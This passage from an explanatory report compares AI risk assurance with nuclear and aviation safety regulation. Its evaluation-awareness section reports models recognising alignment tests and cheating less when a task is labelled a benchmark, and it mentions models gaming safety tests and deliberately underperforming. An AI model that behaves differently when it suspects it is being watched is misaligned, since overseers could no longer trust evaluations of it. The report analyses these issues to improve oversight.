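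This limit covers one answer at a time, so the chance of producing any forbidden answer could be much higher. If a million forbidden answers each have a limit of one in a billion, one of them could turn up as often as once in 1,000 requests. Nobody can list all the forbidden answers and add up their limits, so Emde and colleagues certify their system against a sample. Lowering c tightens the limit but makes the system decline more legitimate answers.

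Restricting an assistant to one subject helps most when the danger lies outside that subject. The health chatbot doesn't need to discuss tax fraud, but an assistant for water engineers has to discuss poisons. To meet a complete-control standard, the developer of the engineers' assistant would have to exclude poisons or limit the assistant to replies that someone had checked in advance. Conventional software could then do much of what the assistant was still allowed to do.

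Probabilistic assurance allows a wider domain than complete control, because the developer can include a dangerous subject and count the failures it expects there. Under Khlaaf's approach, the developer would still need an assessment for each use. Users would also lose some unplanned uses, unless the rules allowed something like a doctor's freedom to prescribe a medicine for a condition it isn't approved to treat. Under either standard, the domain's limits apply only while someone hosts the model and enforces them.

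## Capabilities the developer does not know about

A developer needs to know what its model can do before it can set an operating domain or estimate a risk, and it finds out mainly by testing. A test score is a lower bound on the model's abilities, because the model might do a good deal better if the testers gave it different prompts, better tools or more computing time. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is really about a "testing configuration" if it leaves out the elicitation method.

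### How scores rise without a new model

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured how much a higher token limit can raise scores without any change to the models. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far more tokens per task than published tests usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million raised the score by an average of 11.9 percentage points. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points.

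Some of that gain came from generous scoring. In half the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was right. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Even without feedback, a question counted as solved if any of the model's answers was right. An ordinary user who doesn't know the right answer would gain less. But a hacker does get feedback, by seeing whether an attack works.

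The gains also varied widely. On Humanity's Last Exam they differed by about ten points from model to model, while scores on a software test and a medical test rose by only about 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a small gain doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, since other methods might have worked better. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, the most allowed, so the testers did not find their maximum performance. Newer models generally scored higher with large token budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may underestimate them more.

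A model's measured capabilities also depend on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that published scores combine the model's own ability with the effect of its scaffold. *Frontier Lag* reports that the evaluation group METR found that better elicitation changed results on some agent tasks much more than switching model versions did.

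Further training can also raise a score. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes an existing behaviour more reliable from training that gives the model an ability it could not reach before. Users of a hosted model might bring out an existing ability with a clever prompt or thousands of attempts, but only someone who can train the model has access to an ability that training creates. A risk estimate for released weights has to include both kinds of ability.

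An upper bound on a model's capabilities is much harder to get. METR (2026) tried to find one quickly by testing Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but the tasks were not hard enough. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the mistakes it saw, the trend across earlier models and some information from Anthropic. This method is reasonable, but it depends on the trend continuing.

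### Evaluation awareness

Tests can also be less informative when a model recognises them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Cheema distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would otherwise.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The institute summarised the wider study that included this finding in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the cases were test runs.

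Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure alone doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour. There is some evidence that Fable 5.2, the public version, changes its behaviour when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task on which it often cheated. Adding one line to the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. A model may also respond differently to an announced test than to one it only suspects.

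The effect on a risk estimate could be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs when it considers that it might be in a test, and in 10% of runs when it doesn't. If it considers this in 96% of test runs, the measured rate will be:

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 0.5%

If the same thought occurs in only 5% of real tasks, the model will misbehave in about 9.5% of them, or 19 times the measured rate. A test with the wrong mixture of requests has the same problem, but here the mixture depends on how the model interprets its situation, which testers can't set directly.

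A clean record has the same weakness. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure would normally put the failure rate below 0.3%. But if the model considered that it might be in a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't consider this, and they only put that failure rate below about 7.5%. The number of relevant runs may be even smaller, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

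The gap would close if the model were just as suspicious during ordinary work, so evaluators need to know how often it suspects a test in real use as well as in evaluations. They also need to know how much this suspicion changes its behaviour, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of that for Mythos 5.2. The evidence may sometimes be too weak to use. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the testing company Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

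*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation, because Mythos 5 often reasoned this way about real people. A developer should therefore give more weight to a failed alignment test than to a passed one.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of US models.

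### Three kinds of ignorance

Elicitation and evaluation awareness affect a risk estimate in different ways, so it helps to divide a developer's ignorance into three kinds.

An uncertain number is a quantity that the analyst knows to include but can't measure exactly. In the water-supply example, this might be how often a filter misses a dangerous answer. More trials narrow the range of plausible values, and the remaining uncertainty can be stated in a form such as "below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence".

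The analyst's model of the system, meaning the equations or assumptions behind the estimate, may be wrong. For example, the analyst may have assumed that the filter's misses are independent of the AI's failures, or that the AI behaves in use as it does in tests. Another million trials of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without testing either assumption, but a different kind of test might expose the mistake.

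The calculation omits any failure that nobody has listed. An analyst who estimates how many criminals might ask for help with a poisoning would miss an AI agent at the water company that changes the chlorine dose to save money, however accurate the estimate. Analysts of nuclear reactors have the same problem with unlisted accidents. The lists for frontier AI are probably worse. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on prompts and connected tools. They also say that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

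### A 1% chance that the analysis is wrong

Suppose a developer calculates that its system has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster this year. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the whole analysis is wrong, because of a bad assumption or a missing failure. The overall chance of disaster is then:

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × q

where q is the chance of disaster if the analysis is wrong. Nobody knows q, but the result is high for a wide range of values:

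| Chance of disaster if the analysis is wrong (q) | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 101 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 in a million |

Once q is much above one in 10,000, the calculated risk hardly affects the overall chance. In the second row, if better engineering cut the calculated risk a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the overall chance would fall only from 11 to 10 in a million. Halving the chance that the analysis is wrong would lower it to about 6. A developer in this position should put its effort into checking the analysis, for example by paying outsiders to look for flaws in its assumptions.

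An analysis can also be wrong because it overestimates the risk, and then q could be lower than the calculated risk. The 1% is a guess. In an older industry, someone could check how often past analyses had missed an important kind of accident, but frontier AI has a short record and the systems keep changing. The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that 1% may be too optimistic. In the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

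### MIRI's case against the frameworks

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that AI companies leave this kind of doubt out of their safety policies. They examined policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, most from early 2025. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about superintelligence, but the views are their own.

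Collman and colleagues' main complaint is that the companies list dangers they can foresee, test for those and treat the rest as negligible. None of the five policies states how much risk the company would accept after safeguards, or describes how to estimate it. Collman and colleagues compare the situation to crossing a minefield. The companies try to avoid the mines they can detect, and some work on better detectors, but they have almost no plan for mines they can't yet detect.

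Their case study is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of March 2025, which they consider one of the two strongest. They praise it for recognising that no test can fully capture a model's abilities. But the policy also says that a capability threshold "tells us when we need to upgrade our protections". That would be true only if Anthropic reliably knew when a model had crossed the threshold. A model may score below it and still need the stronger protections because the test missed a capability.

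Persuasion is the sharpest example. In its policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but called the ability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". It also promised a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues think these positions contradict each other. Anthropic could have left persuasion out by showing that the risk was small, but a lack of understanding is no evidence of that. They add in a footnote that Anthropic promised to consider each omitted threat individually, not all of them together. The combined risk can be much larger. If fifty independent threats each have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%.

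The critics want companies to publish risk estimates, including one for dangers that nobody has foreseen. Even "a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes" from unanticipated causes would qualify, because a rough guess at least distinguishes a 20% risk from a 0.2% one. A company could write 0.2% as easily as 5%, and no experiment could settle which was right. But a published guess has to come with reasons, which outsiders can attack, and it would stop a company from treating the risk of unforeseen dangers as zero. The critics also think that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but their criticism of the policies doesn't depend on that.

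Anthropic has since become more open about what it may have missed. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The report also defends the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient", so Anthropic now argues that its list of threats is complete. METR examined the report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

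### Precursor tests and buffers

Defenders of these policies can reply that companies already expect their tests to miss things and allow for it with precursor tests and buffers. A precursor test checks for an easier ability that a model should acquire before the dangerous one. If a model can't plan a simple laboratory procedure, it presumably can't plan a hard one. A buffer is a safety margin, so the developer adds safeguards while the measured ability is still some way below the dangerous level.

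In its September system card, for example, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, the point at which a model could replace rare experts. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous public model. For hacking, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin", so its filters would continue to block some harmless requests. According to Apollo Research (2026), the safety margins in the EU's Code of Practice must also account for uncertainty in the risk assessment, and the Code's elicitation rules aim to keep models from deliberately underperforming in tests.

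Buffers work best when the uncertainty is about a number, but someone still has to choose their size. A developer that had tested its model on Humanity's Last Exam with the usual budget could have added 12 points to the score to cover the average gain that McFadyen and colleagues found. But the gains varied so much that this would have been too little for some models. A larger buffer would cover more models but also put safeguards on more models that don't need them.

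Precursor tests assume that the developer knows which abilities lead to the dangerous one. Collman and colleagues question this in their discussion of Google DeepMind's policy, arguing that several different abilities could each be enough for the same harm, so a model might become able to cause that harm without having the ability the developer tests for. A precursor test also stops showing how close models are to being dangerous once they pass it easily, as happened with METR's hardest tasks and Mythos 5.

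Neither method covers a failure that nobody has listed, since the developer has no threshold to put a buffer around. Abilities tend to rise together, though, so a model that crosses one listed threshold may have crossed unlisted ones as well. A developer could get some indirect protection by responding with broad precautions instead of addressing only the ability it found. The reply therefore answers part of the MIRI critique by showing that companies plan for measurement errors, but a buffer doesn't measure the risk from failures they haven't listed.

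### The effect on both standards

Unknown capabilities weaken both complete control and probabilistic assurance. A developer can't direct or block an ability it doesn't know about, except by restricting the whole system, and an inspector can't check whether the developer controls that ability. A complete-control duty keeps some force after an accident, because the developer can't use ignorance as a defence. Until then, a dangerous ability could remain in a widely used model for months, with no failures on the developer's record, before someone found the prompt that brought it out.

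A calculated bound covers only the failures and assumptions included in the analysis. The 95% confidence in the water-supply example reflects uncertainty about the numbers used, so a regulator would have to require a separate allowance for the chance that the analysis itself is wrong. That allowance could use up the whole risk limit. If the limit is one in 100,000 per year and the analysis has a 1% chance of being wrong, the annual risk given a wrong analysis would have to stay below one in 1,000, even if the calculated risk were zero.

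To meet that limit, the developer would have to show that its analysis is more than 99% reliable, or that a disaster would be unlikely even if the analysis failed. Better tests can help make the analysis more reliable. Making a disaster unlikely after the analysis fails depends on protections that work even if nobody predicted the ability, such as limits on what an agent can reach, an initial release to a few users and a working off switch. A regulator can check these protections with pass-or-fail rules, but someone still has to notice the problem in time to use the switch.

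## Nuclear power: numerical goals, fixed requirements and margins

Since the 1950s, nuclear regulators have overseen reactors, which could kill many people and which nobody can make perfectly safe. In the United States, their legal standard contains no number. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a reactor may run only if the regulator finds that it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The regulator's own rules require it to have "reasonable assurance" that running the plant will not endanger the public. The regulator was originally the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress replaced in 1974 with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress never defined adequate protection, so judges had to decide whether it meant zero risk.

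### Zero risk in the courts

The first contested licence reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). In 1956 the Commission had given a company a provisional permit to build a new type of reactor about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit, and three unions challenged it. The Commission admitted that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release. The Court upheld the permit because the Commission would still have to make a definitive safety finding before the reactor ran. The Court did not rule on how much risk would be acceptable. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The reactor later got its operating licence, and in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant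 and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court addressed whether nuclear plants must pose zero risk in *Citizens for Safe Power, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), a case about the Maine Yankee plant. Both sides agreed that the plant's routine discharges might carry some small risk. The court held that "absolute or perfect assurances are not required", and that neither technology nor public policy allowed such a standard. A plant that complied with the regulations would normally count as safe enough, but opponents could still try to show that special circumstances made the remaining risk unacceptable.

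In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a campaign group argued before the D.C. Circuit that the NRC could never consider cost when it ordered safety improvements to existing plants. The court held that the NRC must set and enforce adequate protection without regard to cost, but may weigh costs when it requires more than that. It added that adequate protection "almost certainly will not" be zero risk. The court struck down the NRC's rule because it let costs affect the minimum level of protection, then accepted a rewritten version in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

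So the US standard is a form of assurance with no stated probability. A court interpreting "reasonable assurance" in the draft of California's SB 1047 would have found decades of nuclear cases in which the phrase did not mean a guarantee.

### The American numbers

For its first two decades, the nuclear industry had no good way to calculate the risk it was accepting. Engineers assumed a severe accident, made pessimistic assumptions about it and showed that the plant could withstand it. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* dates the first method for calculating the risk of ordinary US reactors to 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the NRC state its safety objectives more clearly, and in 1986 the NRC adopted numerical goals.

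The goals compare nuclear risk with risks people already face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Later industry guidance converted these percentages into annual risks of five in ten million for prompt death and two in a million for fatal cancer. The first figure implies that other accidents kill about one American in 2,000 each year.

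Engineers find it hard to trace an accident to a death ten miles away, so the NRC also uses two intermediate figures. The frequency of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats badly, should be less than one in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The frequency of a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should be less than one in 100,000 per reactor-year. A country with 100 reactors that all just met the core-damage figure could expect a core-damage accident about once a century.

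None of these numbers is a licensing requirement. In 1990 the commissioners decided that the calculations were too uncertain for that. They use the goals mainly to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough, and then presume that a plant that follows the regulations is safe enough. If a plant's calculated risk is above the intermediate figures, the NRC expects its owner to propose only changes that lower the risk or leave it about the same.

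The NRC also had trouble defining the harm. In its 1986 policy, it suggested a limit of one in a million per reactor-year for a "large release" but did not define the term. According to the NRC history, the staff stopped trying to define it in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. The policy also has no goal for contaminated land. The 2011 Fukushima accident forced roughly 150,000 people from their homes but caused no prompt deaths from radiation, so a goal about prompt deaths would not cover most of the damage.

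### The British bands

British law requires nuclear operators to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls this reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Operators must adopt a safety measure unless they can show that the money, time and trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a flood barrier costs £3 million and would prevent an average of £2 million in harm. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but ALARP could well require it, because £3 million is not grossly disproportionate to £2 million.

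ONR also sorts risks into three bands: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. The boundaries are a one in 10,000 and a one in a million chance per year that a given person outside the site will die from an accident anywhere on it. The American figure of one in 10,000 is not comparable, because it refers to damage to one reactor, which may hurt nobody.

| Figure | What it measures | Status |
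|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Core damage (US) | Benchmark |
| 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Large early release (US) | Benchmark |
| 5 in 10 million per year | Prompt death of an average person within a mile (US) | Working value for a policy goal |
| 2 in a million per year | Fatal cancer in an average person within ten miles (US) | Working value for a policy goal |
| 1 in 10,000 per year | Death of a person off site from accidents at the site (UK) | Boundary between unacceptable and tolerable; policy |
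| 1 in a million per year | The same (UK) | Boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable; policy |

ALARP applies in all three bands. An operator whose risk is below one in a million must still make cheap improvements, although ONR's inspectors will not usually look for them. The burden of proof is also on the operator, because ONR expects operators to justify their activities with a safety case.

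### A small event tree

To compare a plant with these numbers, engineers use a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident and draw an event tree for each, which branches at every point where a safety system could work or fail.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 20 years on average. The reactor shuts down, but the fuel keeps producing heat, so the plant still has to pump water through it. Two diesel generators should start, but both fail in one case in 1,000. A steam-driven pump can then take over, but it fails one time in ten. If it works, its control batteries last some hours, and one time in 20 nobody restores power before they run out.

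| Path after losing the grid | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diesel starts | 0.05 × 0.999 | 0.04995 | Safe |
| Diesels fail, pump works, power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.00004275 | Safe |
| Diesels fail, pump works, power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.05 | 0.00000225 | Core damage |
| Diesels and pump fail | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.000005 | Core damage |

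The last two rows add up to 7.25 in a million per reactor-year, or about one in 138,000. If the containment building then fails early in one case out of ten, a large early release happens about once in 1.4 million reactor-years. A real assessment has many more trees, for events such as broken pipes, fires and earthquakes. Engineers compare the total with the benchmark.

The figure for the diesels depends heavily on judgement. If each diesel fails once in 100 starts and the failures are independent, both fail only once in 10,000. The example uses one in 1,000 because a bad batch of fuel could stop both. If a flood once in 1,000 years cut the grid connection and ruined the diesels, the pump and the batteries together, it would add one in 1,000 per year to the core-damage frequency. That is about 140 times the total from the tree, so an analyst who forgot the flood would get a precise figure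 that was far too low.

Critics say the results are also inconsistent. The Union of Concerned Scientists compares the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which share a design and an owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, then revised this to twice as likely. Plants of the same design can have different risks because their sites and equipment differ, but a sixfold change after recalculation suggests that the original figures were rough.

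### Accidents a plant must survive

NRC licensing therefore relies mainly on fixed requirements. A plant must be able to withstand a set of specified accidents, called design-basis accidents, regardless of how likely they are. In the best-known one, the largest pipe in the cooling system breaks completely in two. The owner must show that the emergency pumps would still cool the fuel. Under the single-failure rule, it must show this even if any one component of the emergency system also fails, such as a valve that sticks or a diesel generator that doesn't start.

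These deterministic requirements are absolute, but their scope is narrow. An owner that can't show its plant would survive the pipe break fails the requirement, even if such a break might happen only once in a million years. A plant that meets every requirement can still melt down if two components fail at once, or if something happens that isn't on the list.

Defence in depth is the industry's main protection against accidents outside the list. A metal tube surrounds the fuel, the cooling circuit surrounds the tube, and a thick containment building surrounds the circuit. Planners also prefer sites away from cities and prepare evacuations. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety wanted separate targets for preventing a core melt and for containing one. It thought earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures made the calculation so uncertain that owners would struggle to show with high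 confidence that melts were much rarer than one in 10,000 reactor-years. For newer designs, the NRC accepted a target that containment should fail in no more than one core-damage accident in ten, so owners need containment however unlikely they claim a melt is.

### The margin on fuel cladding

The temperature limit for cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, is an example of a safety margin. Cladding is made of a zirconium alloy and normally runs at about 350°C. After a pipe break, it heats up and reacts with steam, which makes it brittle and releases hydrogen and more heat. Under NRC rules, its calculated temperature in a design-basis accident must stay below 1,204°C (2,200°F). Zirconium melts at around 1,850°C, but the limit is much lower because brittle cladding can shatter when cold water reaches it.

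Suppose that an engineer's most realistic calculation gives a peak of 900°C. Under the traditional method, the rules require the engineer to assume that the reactor starts at 102% of its licensed power and that the fuel produces 20% more heat after shutdown than an old industry standard predicts. If these assumptions raise the result to 1,100°C, the plant passes at 104°C below the 1,204°C limit, while the realistic margin is 304°C.

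Since 1988 owners have been able to use realistic calculations instead, if they account for the uncertainty. A common method is to run the simulation 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and take the highest temperature. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs would be no hotter than that, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. So few runs are enough because the method allows up to one possible run in 20 to be hotter. The method also assumes that the simulation models the physics correctly.

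Engineers' understanding of the physics has sometimes been incomplete. Experiments in the 2000s found that cladding absorbs hydrogen over years of use, which can make it brittle after less reaction with steam than the rules had assumed. Part of the margin was therefore smaller than engineers had thought. They could find this out by heating used cladding in a laboratory until it broke.

### The method's record

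The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first full risk assessment of US reactors. It estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, which had compared the danger from reactors to that from meteorites.

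Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radiation reached the public. The accident made the method look better than the fixed rules, because regulators had concentrated on a huge pipe breaking, while the 1975 study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk.

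Both approaches failed at Fukushima. An earthquake cut the plant's grid connection, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded its diesel generators and most of its batteries. The owner had designed the plant for a wave of less than six metres, so the fixed requirement was based on too small an accident. Japanese probabilistic risk assessments mostly left out tsunamis. Three reactors melted down because one cause had disabled several layers of protection at once.

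Critics of the industry often compare the calculated rates with the actual accident record. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. This is a rate of one in 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 times the American benchmark. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives about one in 6,700. Broader counts that include early and experimental reactors, such as the one near Detroit, give higher rates.

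The industry replies that this average is a poor guide to a plant operating today. The Chernobyl reactor had an unstable design and no Western-style containment. Fukushima's three meltdowns had a single cause, so they are not independent evidence. Owners have also added equipment and training after each accident.

The statistics support part of this reply. If the true rate were one in 10,000, 20,000 reactor-years would produce two accidents on average, with a 32% chance of three or more, so three accidents are consistent with the benchmark. But many US plants have calculated rates closer to one in 50,000, and if that had been the true rate worldwide, the chance of three or more accidents would have been under 1%. This doesn't refute the American figures, since nobody calculated such a rate for Chernobyl, but it does suggest that a regulator should hesitate before relying on a calculated rate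 far below anything the record can confirm. The improvements after each accident lower the risk, but they also show that the previous analysis had missed something.

### Licensing reform in 2026

Risk estimates for new reactor designs are at least ten times lower than for existing plants, according to the NRC history. US policy is moving towards faster approval. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to develop an optional framework for new types of reactor, with more reliance on calculated risk. Under guidance the NRC endorsed in 2020, designers plot each possible accident on a chart of frequency against radiation dose. The chart includes a line, which NRC staff warned is not a regulatory limit.

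An executive order of May 2025 went further, directing the NRC to overhaul its regulations by November 2026 and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order can change the NRC's procedures and many of its rules, but only Congress can change the requirement of adequate protection. So the main dispute in 2026 is about how much evidence the NRC needs to find that a reactor provides adequate protection, and how quickly it can make that finding.

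Britain is revising its guidance too. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps ALARP, safety cases and defence in depth. It tells inspectors to aim for an overall balance of safety rather than apply each principle rigidly.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

The way the NRC uses its goals may be the most useful idea for AI. A regulator could publish a figure for the maximum acceptable risk from frontier models long before any developer could prove that it met it. The regulator would use the figure to judge whether its fixed requirements were strict enough, and would license models that met those requirements. The AI laws and bills described earlier contain no such figure.

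Layered defenses also work for AI, if the layers don't all depend on the same thing. Limits on what an agent can access are like a containment building, because they reduce the damage even when the model misbehaves. A second language model that checks the first adds less protection, since one jailbreak might defeat both, just as one flood can disable two diesel generators in the same basement. Margins are harder to apply. A developer can add safeguards before a model reaches a score considered dangerous, but it has no equivalent of the tests that heat fuel cladding until it breaks, so it can't tell how far that score is from real danger.

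Justice Douglas's worry about momentum also applies to AI. A developer spends a great deal on training a model before anyone can test the finished product, and a regulator may then find it hard to refuse permission. The two-stage licence for nuclear plants was meant to deal with this problem by warning the company that it was building at its own risk.

Nuclear engineers have two kinds of knowledge that AI developers lack. They understand reactor physics well enough to simulate accidents that have never happened, whereas AI developers, as Touzet and colleagues point out, have no complete blueprint of their own systems' internal logic. Nuclear engineers also have failure data on parts. Plants test their diesel generators regularly, so analysts can use thousands of attempts to estimate the chance that one fails to start. A new AI model has no parts with a record like that, and its predecessor's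 record may not apply to it. An event tree for an AI system can have the same branches, but for now experts would have to guess many of the probabilities.

Reactor assessments also usually leave out deliberate attacks, which plants handle through separate security rules. For AI, deliberate misuse is one of the main risks, and an attacker who fails on one branch of the tree will look for another.

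Under ONR's draft, inspectors may "concentrate primarily on the hazard" where the hazard is high or the risk is uncertain. For an AI system, they would start with the worst thing it could do with its access, and cut that access before arguing about how likely that outcome is.

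## Aviation: one in a billion, and software that cannot be tested to it

The NRC uses its numerical goals to judge whether its rules as a whole are strict enough. Aircraft regulators apply numbers to each way the equipment on a new design could fail. The US rule for large aircraft, section 25.1309, requires failures to be less likely the worse their effects would be. The rule sets these limits only in phrases, such as "extremely improbable" for failures that could destroy the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts figures on those phrases in its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Manufacturers may follow this guidance or use another method that the agency accepts.

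### The scale of severity and probability

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to do their work reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
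| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The probabilities are averages over the expected flying hours of every aircraft of the type. A failure that doesn't affect safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, has no probability limit.

The FAA treats the figures as aids to judgement. Because data on part failures are imprecise, it may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit for a catastrophic failure. But an acceptable value isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

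The one-in-a-billion limit is less strict for a large fleet than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a catastrophic failure that just met the limit would have about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. If each aircraft had 100 such possible failures, the fleet would average about ten accidents.

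The figure comes from the supersonic airliner Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all system failures together to cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

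1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because aircraft built to them and the other rules have had an acceptable record. The number is based on a rough accident rate, a guessed share of accidents caused by system failures, and an assumed count of catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft. An aircraft with 500 such conditions could meet the limit on each one and still have five times the total risk originally allowed.

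### No single failure may be catastrophic

Under a separate deterministic requirement, no single failure may cause a catastrophic one, even if the part involved would break only once in a trillion hours. The FAA makes an exception only when any experienced person would agree that the failure would not occur, and it forbids using probability to show this.

Manufacturers therefore install backups, which work only if the backup doesn't fail for the same reason as the main system. Suppose two computers control an aircraft's tail, and the aircraft is lost if both fail in the same hour. Each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in an hour is:

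1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

That is ten times better than the limit. Now suppose that 1% of each computer's failures have a common cause that stops both, such as a fault in a shared power supply. The chance of such a failure is:

1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million

The common-cause failure is 100 times as likely as the limit allows and 1,000 times as likely as two independent failures. If engineers made each computer ten times as reliable, the chance of two independent failures would fall a hundredfold, but the chance of a common-cause failure would still be ten times the limit. Adding a third computer on the same power supply wouldn't protect against a failure of that supply. To meet the limit with the original computers, the engineers would have to reduce the share of failures that have a common cause from one in 100 to about one in 11,000, for example by giving each computer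 its own power supply.

The FAA puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer by defining a single failure to include any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other". Engineers have to look for leaks, fires, shared sensors and maintenance mistakes that could defeat both the main system and its backup.

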